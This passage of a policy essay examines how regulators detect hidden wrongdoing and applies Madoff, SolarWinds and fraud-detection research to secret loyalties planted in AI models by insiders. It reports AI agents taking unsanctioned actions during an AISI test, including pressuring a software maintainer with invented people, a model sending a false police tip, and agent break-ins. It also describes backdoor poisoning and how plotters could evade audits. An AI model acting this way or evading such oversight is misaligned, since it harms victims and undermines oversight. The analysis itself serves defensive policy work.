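If the examiners can be wrong by as much as 12, they might estimate 50, which fits both 40 and 60, so the state again can't tell which is right. In this example the largest possible error has to be less than 10, half of what a rescue adds. Even when it is just below that limit, traders may come to expect mistakes by the state, and their expectations then make the price harder to interpret, which causes those mistakes. The state may intervene too often if it watches share prices, and too seldom if it watches the price of debt.

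This is what Bond and colleagues mean when they call market prices and the regulator's own information complements. In their model, the less the regulator knows independently, the less it can learn from the price, even though traders know the firm's condition perfectly. The model therefore implies that a regulator cannot rely on good market data to save money on examiners.

### The same reasoning applied to a plot

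The following example applies Bond and colleagues' work to power grabs, which they did not write about. Suppose an honest AI developer is worth 100, while one whose leaders are plotting to seize power is worth 150 because the plot would enrich its shareholders. Traders know which kind of developer it is. The state wants to stop plotters but won't restrain a company without evidence.

Suppose that intervention removes the gain from the plot and does no other damage. If traders expect the state to stop the plot, the plotting company trades at 100, like an honest one, and the state has no reason to act. If they expect the state to do nothing, the price rises to 150 and reveals the plot, so the state acts, contrary to what traders expected. The same contradiction arises with the weak bank. The state could avoid it by restraining every developer that trades at 100, but then it would not be using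 the price to identify plotters.

The outcome changes if intervention hurts shareholders badly. If prosecutions and seizures would cut the plotting company's value to 50, traders who know about the plot and expect the state to intervene will pay only 50, while an honest developer still trades at 100. The state sees the price of 50, concludes that there is a plot and intervenes, as the traders expected. Bond and colleagues prove a related result for failing firms. If the regulator's intervention makes the shares less valuable, for instance because the regulator hurriedly sells a bank's assets to pay depositors, the price remains a reliable guide however little the regulator knows.

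A government would therefore learn less from the share price if it were known to spare innocent shareholders than if it were known to be harsh on the company. This is a hidden drawback of a mild response, though it would be strange to punish pension savers to make a share price more informative.

Real prices would be less clear, because a developer might also trade at 50 after its latest model failed. Public information could help here, since a company with booming sales and a collapsing share price would at least deserve a closer look. In the case where intervention only removes the gain, officials would need independent evidence of the plot itself, which even auditors may fail to find.

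The larger problem is the assumption that traders have the relevant information. This is a reasonable simplification for a bank, because its borrowers, lenders and customers each see part of its condition, and prices can combine what they know. But if only a few insiders know about a secret plan, traders may have no information about it for prices to reflect.

### Could the state make prices more informative?

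The most effective of the remedies that Bond and colleagues consider is a second market, in a contract that pays $1 if the state intervenes and nothing otherwise. In the bank example, when the share price is 60, a contract price of $1 means that the bank is weak and traders expect a rescue, while a contract price of zero means that the bank is sound. The state can then act correctly even if it has no information of its own.

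Such a contract would also make a bet on a secret plot possible to settle, since open state intervention is a public event. But the plotters could watch the price too. If it jumped, they would know that someone had talked, and they might speed up their plans or destroy evidence. They could also buy the other side of the contract to hold the price down, which people who control a large AI company could easily afford to do in a small market.

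Announcing a fixed rule, such as a promise to investigate any developer whose shares fall by half, helps less. Traders would take the rule into account, and Bond and colleagues prove that under any rule based on the price alone, the state will sometimes intervene when it would rather not, or fail to when it should.

These results assume that the price already reflects everything traders know. Bond and Goldstein (2015) model how that information gets into the price. In their model, each speculator dislikes risk and has a rough idea of how a firm is doing. When a government uses its own information to support weak firms, it reduces speculators' potential losses, so they trade more on what they know and the price becomes more informative. When the government follows the price instead, speculators lose this protection and trade less. Bond and Goldstein conclude that a government planning moderate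 support should commit in advance to relying on the price somewhat less than would seem best when it intervenes.

The opposite holds if the government makes bad outcomes worse for shareholders, for instance by closing weak banks. The government then adds to speculators' risk when it acts on its own information, and they trade more boldly if it follows the price instead. A government that only took away a plotter's gains would be closer to the first case, because it would reduce the difference in value between companies.

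The two papers also differ on whether officials should publish what they find. In the earlier one, publishing helps a moderately well-informed regulator, because traders no longer have to guess what it will do. Bond and Goldstein find that publishing facts about the firm removes speculators' advantage and so their reason to trade, while publishing the government's policy goals encourages them to trade. Which effect matters more probably depends on how widely the information has already spread. Bond and Goldstein's concern seems more relevant to a secret that few traders know, since the price will reflect the secret only if someone has enough to gain by trading on it.

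They do agree that a government should not let market prices replace its own inquiries. Better inspections of AI developers would help officials directly and make the developers' share prices easier to interpret.

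## How fast states act when no market presses them

Harms concealed for months or years, such as a fraud or an intrusion into government computers, show how a state acts when no run or market crash forces it to hurry. In these cases, slow detection is easy to confuse with slow action afterwards. In the best-documented case, a fraud lasted sixteen years, and people were describing it to the regulator for most of that time, so slow detection alone doesn't explain how long it lasted.

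### Madoff and the SEC

Bernard Madoff was a New York stockbroker and a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market's board. He also ran an investment business that claimed remarkably steady profits. It was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid withdrawals out of other investors' deposits. When he confessed in December 2008, he put the losses at about $50 billion.

The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, then spent eight months finding out why the agency had missed the fraud. His staff searched about 3.7 million e-mails and interviewed 122 people. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told senators that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since June 1992, some of them more than once:

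| When | What reached the SEC |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Allegations that an unregistered company was offering "100%" safe investments. All its customers' money was with Madoff. |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | An analysis of Madoff's claimed returns. The last version listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". |
| May 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager's doubts that Madoff was trading options in the volume he claimed. |
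| April 2004 | Another firm's internal e-mails, which SEC examiners came across. One explained step by step why Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading. |
| October 2005 | A warning from an anonymous informant who had decided to withdraw more than $5 million. |
| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" who alleged that Madoff had mixed a client's money with his own firm's. The second letter added that he kept two sets of records. |

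The SEC investigated Madoff's investment business twice and examined it three times. Its staff never completed the basic test for a Ponzi scheme, which is to ask an independent third party whether the trades took place. In 1992 they relied on Madoff to supply records from the central depository that holds US securities, instead of asking the depository itself. Kotz thinks there was an "excellent chance" that a direct request would have exposed Madoff that year.

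The examinations of 2004 and 2005 looked mainly for front-running, trading ahead of one's own customers' orders. Two offices conducted nearly identical examinations at the same time, and neither knew about the other's until Madoff mentioned it. One team drafted a letter asking a dealers' association for trading data but never sent it, because the data would have taken too long to review. In the other examination, an official asked a financial institution for the trades that Madoff said he cleared there. The institution replied that the account had no activity in that period, and the official did nothing further.

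SEC enforcement staff opened an investigation in 2006 after receiving the list of 30 red flags. They soon caught Madoff in lies. They also learned that he had held no options on a date they had asked about, but they didn't follow this up. They turned down the complainant's offers of more evidence. Most of their work concerned whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. He had to register that year, but the SEC's adviser unit didn't examine him afterward.

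Kotz found no sign of bribery or of interference by senior officials. The staff were inexperienced and tended to accept even Madoff's implausible explanations. At the hearing, published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby complained that Madoff had received more deference than the people who reported him. The failed examinations also did harm, because Madoff reassured some hesitant investors by telling them that the SEC had examined him.

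The scheme ended when investors asked for their money. In a sworn statement, *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff*, the FBI agent Cacioppi says that in the first week of December 2008 Madoff told a senior employee that investors had asked for some $7 billion. That was roughly 40% of the $17.1 billion he had told the SEC he managed. On 10 December he admitted to two employees that the business was "one big lie", and said he would give himself up in about a week, after paying $200–300 million to selected employees, family and friends. FBI agents came to his apartment the next day, and he told them there was no innocent explanation. The SEC charged him that same day and asked a court to freeze his assets (SEC, 2008).

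So the SEC took more than sixteen years to act on complaints about Madoff, but acted within a day of learning that he had confessed. The investors whose withdrawals led to the confession probably didn't suspect fraud. Many people needed cash that autumn, and he couldn't pay them all. A market signal ended the fraud, but it had little to do with the evidence sent to the SEC. The scheme might have lasted much longer if Madoff hadn't had to pay investors on demand.

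### Who exposes corporate fraud

One notorious failure is a poor basis for a general claim about regulators. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits. They dropped foreign firms, firms with less than $750 million in assets, and suits that courts dismissed or companies settled for under $3 million, since such suits are often frivolous. After a few more exclusions, they had 216 cases. Strictly speaking, these are alleged frauds, because nearly all such suits settle without any admission of guilt.

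For each case, the economists read around 800 news articles to find out who had set off the scandal, which was not always the person who became famous for it. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower. Short sellers have reasons to stay anonymous, so the economists credited them with setting off a scandal whenever short selling had been unusually heavy in the three months before the news.

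In about 30% of the cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
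| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Banks exposed none of the frauds, though one might expect them to watch their borrowers closely. Industry regulators found nearly twice as many as the SEC, although policing securities fraud is the SEC's job and not theirs. Dyck and colleagues think this is because industry regulators and employees come across the evidence in their normal work, whereas the SEC has to search for it.

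The study also tested whether share prices had signalled the frauds before they were revealed. In the two days around the revelation, the companies' shares fell by about 20% on average, after adjusting for the market, but there were few unusual falls in the fortnight before. Investors mostly did not react until the frauds were revealed.

People who could expose a fraud often had good reasons not to. Of the employees who blew the whistle under their own names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a client lost that client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. Financial rewards help to offset these risks. In health care, where frauds often cheat the government and the law gives informants 15–30% of the money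 the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries.

### How much stays hidden

These figures cover only detected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many go undetected. About a fifth of large listed US companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, all of them needed a new auditor, and journalists, short sellers and the new auditors searched their accounts for similar fraud.

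Suppose a fraction *F* of companies commit fraud and a fraction *d* of frauds come to light in normal times. Outsiders then see fraud at a fraction *F* × *d* of ordinary companies. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, outsiders saw fraud at the full fraction *F* of those. Dividing one by the other gives

*d* = (fraud exposed at other companies) / (fraud exposed at former Andersen clients)

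If, to use invented numbers, fraud came to light at 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients, the method would give an estimate of one third for the share of fraud exposed in normal times. But even intense scrutiny misses some fraud. If the true figure at Andersen's clients were 8%, the share exposed in normal times would be only a quarter. The method therefore tends to overstate how much fraud people normally discover.

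The results depend on what counts as fraud:

| Type of misconduct | Share exposed in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 29% |
| Accounting restatements, without clerical errors | 34% |
| All alleged securities fraud | 47% |
| Misstatements that led to SEC enforcement | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval 24–45%). They give most weight to the first two rows because Enron's collapse prompted everyone to look for accounting tricks. Fewer people were looking for other offenses that count as securities fraud, such as price-fixing. They estimate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

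Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse than other companies on any of the eight measures the economists compared for 1998–2000, before the scandal. This suggests that the extra frauds were not simply the result of Andersen having more dishonest clients, which would have made them weak evidence about scrutiny. The economists also counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the scrutiny could not have changed anyone's decision to start one. The comparison is reasonably convincing for accounting fraud, but it gives no direct estimate for a secret loyalty in an AI system, which an accountant would not look for and might not recognise.

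### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds intrusion targeted the government's own networks. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that thousands of organisations used to manage their computer networks. Intruders got into the company's systems by September 2019, and from March 2020 its customers were installing updates that contained the intruders' code. About 18,000 customers received these updates. US officials later said that the intruders had then broken into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

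A private security firm, FireEye, discovered this before the government did. It began investigating after its staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. On 8 December 2020 it announced that somebody had broken into its network. It then traced the break-in to Orion and published its findings on Sunday 13 December. That night the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion and to confirm by noon on Monday that they had done so. The order was already in force when the market opened on Monday and SolarWinds' shares fell sharply.

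Detection took about nine months from the first infected updates, but CISA's order to disconnect the program came within hours of FireEye's publication. Establishing who was responsible took considerably longer. US agencies called the operation "likely Russian in origin" in early January 2021, and the government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions in mid-April. CISA could act in December without knowing who was responsible because its order didn't accuse anyone.

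The US Justice Department had an earlier chance to discover the breach. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the department had noticed suspicious traffic from one of its Orion servers in May 2020 and called in outside experts, but that neither the department nor the experts realised how serious the problem was.

### Two quick responses in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Its AI had found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two US encryption standards. On 3 December NIST, the US agency that sets those standards, announced that it had assessed the research and remained confident in the standards (NIST, 2026).

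NIST had an unusually easy task. Anthropic had given the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and their assessment came out on the same day as the papers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice grows, but the standards keep that dimension fixed at 256 and increase security in a different way. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations, which is also far more than older attacks need, and those are already impractical. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic also saw no practical risk to current security.

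NIST thus had a public argument to check and experts who had already checked it. It could conclude that no emergency measures were needed, and it advised organisations to speed up their planned move to quantum-resistant encryption. If NIST also saw the results early, it had up to seventeen days rather than three. The statement also mentions a report from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, so Anthropic's papers may not have been the only reason for the statement's timing.

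In the other case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found the problem on its own machines. In July, it was measuring how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

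This activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within an hour of the alert, staff had reviewed the agent's activity, stopped every run and isolated the machines. The institute had made the incident public by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) was published. Its study of why the agents had behaved this way followed on 23 October, according to AISI.

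An hour is fast, but the institute owned the computers and needed nobody's permission to switch them off. It was also somewhat lucky to detect the behaviour, because it had no system for watching the test as it ran and the alert came from general network monitoring. AISI admits that watching the test live could have caught the behaviour sooner.

How quickly other authorities responded is harder to establish. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, among other things, in a consumer protection inquiry that began in the summer. It is unclear whether the British test is one of those incidents, so the inquiry can't be used to measure how fast a regulator reacted to the test.

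### Why a warning is sometimes not enough

With detection and action kept apart, the cases look like this:

| Case | From the start until someone noticed | From then until effective state action |
|---|---|---|
| Madoff | Unknown, but the SEC had a complaint by 1992 | Over 16 years after the first complaint, one day after the confession |
| SolarWinds | About 9 months from the first infected updates | Hours after FireEye published its findings |
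| Lattice results | The finder announced them | 3 days after publication |
| AISI test | About 3 days | Within an hour |

States tend to act quickly when a credible party tells them about a problem and slowly when they have to find it themselves. Madoff's case doesn't quite fit this pattern, because a professional analyst told the SEC what he was doing, and gave reasons, more than eight years before the fraud ended.

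The analyst showed the SEC that Madoff's returns were next to impossible, but he could not give it proof, so the agency had to establish what was really happening. In other cases, officials had little left to prove. FireEye could point to malicious code that any competent engineer could examine, Anthropic's papers contained the whole mathematical argument, and the AISI staff could read a record of what the agents had done. The SEC had to build a case against Madoff, who was respected and had an answer to every question, and it moved quickly only once he had confessed. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who never finished their enforcement memorandum, were also trying to build a case against managers who had their own explanations.

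A warning about a plot at an AI developer could be of either kind. An engineer who copied the training data and instructions used to plant a secret loyalty would be in a position similar to FireEye's. One who had noticed only odd behaviour and evasive executives would be in a position closer to the analyst's, and the company would no doubt have a plausible explanation. Officials might also find the claim much harder to check than Madoff's trades. A single letter to the securities depository could have exposed him, but no independent institution keeps a record of what a company has trained its models to do.

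The quick responses took little effort, and hardly anyone opposed them. CISA disconnected a program, NIST published a statement, and AISI stopped its own experiment. None of them had to confront a powerful company that denied wrongdoing. The Madoff case is an exception, since the government asked a court to freeze his assets within a day of his confession. States can evidently use coercive powers quickly when they are sure of their facts. In the SolarWinds case, the US government took four months to be that sure a foreign intelligence service was responsible.

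### The cases nobody knows about

All of these cases are flawed as evidence because somebody eventually discovered them. Suppose that 100 companies conceal a fraud, that 33 of the frauds come to light after two years on average, and that the other 67 never do. A researcher with a complete list of known frauds would report an average time to detection of two years, even though the typical fraud in the group is never detected. Dyck and colleagues estimate that a third of frauds come to light, which suggests that the real distortion may be about this large.

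The distortion is probably worse for AI plots than for fraud. A Ponzi scheme needs a constant supply of new money and tends to collapse when it runs out, and many accounting frauds must hide a growing shortfall. These frauds eventually come to light even if no regulator investigates. An AI's secret loyalty needs almost no upkeep and could stay in place until the person it serves decided to use it.

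Selection can also make states look slower than they are. Madoff's fraud is so well documented because the SEC failed so badly, and a fraud that an examiner catches in its first year does not get a 450-page report. Dyck and colleagues similarly note that a company's board may keep a fraud out of the public record by stopping it early, so their data understate how well internal controls work. Some AI plots might likewise end when the first engineer refuses to help, and outsiders would never hear of them.

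The Andersen experiment suggests another reason not to treat the one-third figure as fixed. When people had a strong reason to look, they found about three times as much accounting fraud as usual. These frauds already existed, in companies that had auditors, a regulator and a share price.

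## Alarms that could do the work of a price

The run on Silicon Valley Bank was public, produced a cash deficit nobody could dispute, set a deadline and gave thousands of customers a reason to demand action. Other alarms can do the same, but usually only if somebody designs them to. Lawmakers have recently begun to create alarms for frontier AI developers, mostly to catch accidents rather than plots to seize power.

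### Incident reports

California's frontier AI law, known as SB 53, took effect in 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

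| Critical safety incident | Would a hidden loyalty to the chief executive count? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authority, and a person is hurt or killed | Not until somebody is hurt, and perhaps not even then if the chief executive had authorised the change |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | Only late in a violent plot, if at all |
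| The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed | Probably not, because the model obeys the person who runs the developer |
| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A coup in which AI systems follow a chief executive's orders has a human overseer, and a bloodless one might do no damage that the act recognises. The act also excludes losses in the value of shares, so a crash in the developer's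 share price would not count.

The last row of the table is the most promising. The developer is normally the company, so a model that deceived the company's security team on the chief executive's behalf might qualify. Lawmakers could make the definition clearer by adding undisclosed training that favours a particular person. In either case, though, the company would have to report it, and the only people there who knew would be the plotters, who would not report themselves.

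A report under SB 53 also has little in common with a run. It is exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only a yearly summary without names. The developer must report within 15 days, but the state has no deadline for responding. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

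One of the law's first tests came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks that was a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state's attorney general investigated anyway and sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A public attack on a known victim led to state action even though the reporting law didn't apply.

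OpenAI did notify the European authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets the deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health or property. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. This might cover a power grab, though probably only after the plotters had started violating people's rights. GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

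New York and Illinois have also enacted reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reports. The act was due to take effect in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes both laws as inspired by SB 53, so they may well leave the same gap.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA dated October 2026, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning that neither its operator nor an attacker directed them. This sensibly separates misbehaving AI from hacking, but it would miss a secretly loyal model, because that model would be following instructions.

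The main objection to all these rules is that they depend on the developer's own reports. Even a developer that wants to comply can be slow. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer adds that a candid report shows what a company knew and when, which is useful to anyone who wants to sue it. GovAI therefore suggests trying out some legal protection for early, candid reports, along with independent investigations and rules on which data developers must keep.

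Reporting duties would force plotters to lie more often and to more people. SB 53 already bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Plotters would have to recruit or deceive whoever writes that summary. This is a real obstacle today, but it would be smaller if an AI system wrote the summary.

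### Staff who might speak up

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. But that term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only ran the training that planted a loyalty in a model might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law.

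Planting a loyalty in a model may not itself be illegal, but the way it is done may violate SB 53. The act requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders. An engineer who saw an executive bypass the usual approvals could therefore report a breach of the company's own rules, which is far easier to show than a planned coup.

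The act also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints, and they may not have to show a complaint to a director it accuses. If a covered employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The act offers informants no reward, although rewards seem to help expose fraud in American health care.

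A whistleblower's warning goes to officials in private and sets no deadline for them. How hard it is to dispute depends on what the employee can copy. It also requires an employee. Forethought warns that AI systems could do the research for a coup without any human workers who might blow the whistle. Suppose everyone who learns of a plot without joining it has the same chance of reporting it, independently of the others:

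| People who know | Chance of a report if each has a 5% chance | Chance of a report if each has a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 5% | 15% |

The percentages are invented, and real colleagues influence one another. Still, the calculation suggests that legal protection adds most when only a few people know, because a company with 50 potential informants would probably have had a leak anyway. Protection can't help if nobody outside the plot knows.

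One answer is to require several people from different departments to approve every change to a frontier model's training. Managers will object that this slows research, and their objection will be fair if AI systems do most of the work and people sign forms they barely understand. Forethought also proposes that AI systems used for research refuse to help insert secret loyalties. An executive could try to train the systems not to refuse, but would need another person or system to do it, and the attempt might leave evidence.

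### Watching from outside

Outsiders can also look for warning signs without relying on anyone at the company. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied whether investigators could use openly available information to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 experts from fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation, and listed 12 observable traces. They considered two threats: an agent that escapes and acquires resources, and an agent that an institution deploys legitimately but that gradually goes beyond what its operators intended.

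An escaped AI has to hide from its developer, who would normally want to help find it. Human plotters run the developer, so some of the traces are much less useful against them. The first two columns below come from Bollinger and colleagues, and the last is an inference from their work:

| Trace | Feasibility and value for detecting AI outside human control | Use against human plotters |
|---|---|---|
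| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High feasibility, medium value | Good if they need factories, weapons or unusual contracts |
| Conversations with AI that users publish | High feasibility, high value | Might reveal a clumsy loyalty, but probably not a narrow one |
| Traffic to the companies whose computers run AI models | Medium feasibility, high value | Poor, because a developer uses its own models heavily anyway |
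| An AI's explanations don't match its actions | Medium feasibility, high value | Useful to a customer such as an army, but less so inside the company |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on other computers | Low feasibility (high with a regulator's access), high value | Poor, because the model can stay where it is |

The traffic trace loses the most value when the actor is a frontier developer. Bollinger and colleagues consider it the most reliable place to look for an advanced agent, because every step of the agent's reasoning needs computing power and only a few cloud companies supply it. An unknown customer using an enormous amount of computing power would stand out. But a frontier developer already uses that much, and a cloud company that rents it chips may know how much it computes without knowing what for.

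Even for AI outside human control, they conclude that open sources alone cannot detect the problem in real time or with high confidence. Much of the most useful evidence, such as a company's internal logs, is private. The methods have not been tested on a confirmed case because there hasn't been one. I expect open sources to do worse at detecting human plotters, who can decide what goes into the company's logs.

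But one of their findings may carry over fairly well. As agents prove useful, the people supervising them check their work less and hand over authority they never meant to give. Job advertisements, filings and interviews with former staff might show that a developer had replaced most of its security team with AI, or that one executive now approved everything. Such evidence would reveal an opportunity for a plot, which is worth knowing about even without evidence of anyone's intentions.

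Outside monitoring would produce many false alarms. If monitors checked 20 developers every month and flagged innocent ones 5% of the time, they would raise about 12 false alarms a year, and officials would soon stop reading them. The monitors could reply that a flag should lead only to an inspection, which is a milder step than an arrest. Like a share price, a noisy outside signal is most useful to officials who can also look inside the company. Bollinger and colleagues therefore want an independent international monitoring body to work with governments' AI safety institutes, and they want cloud companies to share data with it.

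### Checks on the training itself

Guarding against secret loyalties requires checks closer to the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend four in *AI Integrity*: securing the computers used to build AI, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring its behaviour in use so that people can block harmful actions. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives will get the necessary research funded.

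Data audits show why a reliable alarm is hard to build. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of very different sizes. Suppose an auditor reads a million documents chosen at random from a collection of a billion. The auditor has only about a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250, and may not recognise one as malicious. The experiment may understate how many documents insiders would need, because its models were small by current standards and a backdoor is simpler than a loyalty that guides a model in every situation. But insiders could also add their material in a late stage of training, where they control exactly what the model learns.

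Audits of finished models can miss hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's auditors rarely detected a planted one, which makes secure training records more valuable. Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats. If an independent body held a copy of a developer's training logs, investigators could check a whistleblower's tip against it, much as the SEC could have checked Madoff's trades with the securities depository. The log would show when the model was trained, on what data and with whose approval, and the company could not easily dispute it.

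Such a log has to be secure even against the people in charge. A company's security team can guard against foreign spies, but it reports to the chief executive. Forethought therefore asks for security that works against senior executives, and for developers to share information about how they use their computing power. It also wants several independent groups to have access to the most capable models, so that outside auditors don't have to rely on much weaker AI.

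Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some, such as government oversight, are beyond one person's control, and that leaders may never consider a coup if they see no clear opportunity. The second point is hard to test, but it matters here because a plot that nobody starts doesn't need to be detected. Against leaders who do attempt a coup, a safeguard is more useful if removing it sets off an alarm.

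### Thresholds with the response decided in advance

American banking law has a mechanism of this kind, called prompt corrective action. Between 1980 and 1990, more than a thousand savings institutions failed, at a cost of about $100 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that ties what regulators must do to a bank's capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The rules use several ratios, and the table shows a simplified version:

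| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 6.5% of risk-weighted assets | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% to 6.5% | Limits on some kinds of deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for instance by making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
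| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators generally have 90 days to take over the bank |

Regulators decided how to respond years earlier, when no particular bank was lobbying them, so they don't have to prove that anyone did wrong or persuade colleagues that this is the right time to act.

The rule's weakness is that it relies on capital, which GAO regards as a lagging indicator because it falls only after a bank has recorded its losses. A bank can be in trouble long before that. If the rule had counted SVB's paper losses on bonds the bank meant to hold to maturity, SVB would have had only about a ninth of its highest-quality capital left at the end of 2022. GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers other than capital. They did, but never added any.

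Such a trigger could have used the ratio of uninsured deposits to assets. According to GAO, this ratio never fell below 70% at SVB or 63% at Signature between 2018 and 2022, while the median for similar banks was 31–41%. A trigger set at 60% would have flagged both banks throughout the five years before they failed. Whether that would have been a good warning or five years of false alarms depends on what the trigger required. It would have been reasonable to make the banks hold more cash, but not to close them in 2018.

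For an AI developer, the closest thing to capital is a model's score on safety tests. It is an even worse indicator, since insiders can train a model to hide what it would do. A better set of triggers would measure who can change the model and whether outsiders can check. The following examples are invented:

| Trigger | Response fixed in advance | How plotters might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 0.5% of computing power has no matching entry in the training logs | Outside engineers inspect within two days | Disguise the work as an ordinary job |
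| Someone changes a model's training without the required approvals | The company may not release the model until auditors have examined the change | Put pressure on those who approve |
| Only a few executives can use a new model for more than 30 days | A government testing body gets the same access | Keep renaming the model as a test version |
| The logs stop, or the company shuts out an auditor, for more than a day | Government agencies stop installing the company's new models | Keep the logs running but falsify them |

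The computing threshold has to be low because a leader could do a great deal with 1% of the developer's computing power. But planting a secret loyalty in a model might take much less than 0.5%, so the approval rule would have to catch that.

Triggers like these could provide much of what a run provides. Whether a log has stopped is hard to dispute. The law sets the deadline and can require the state to announce a breach at once. Suspending installations would also create pressure to act, because agencies would want their updates. But they would probably push for a quick restart more than for a thorough inquiry, so an auditor, not the agencies, should decide when the suspension ends.

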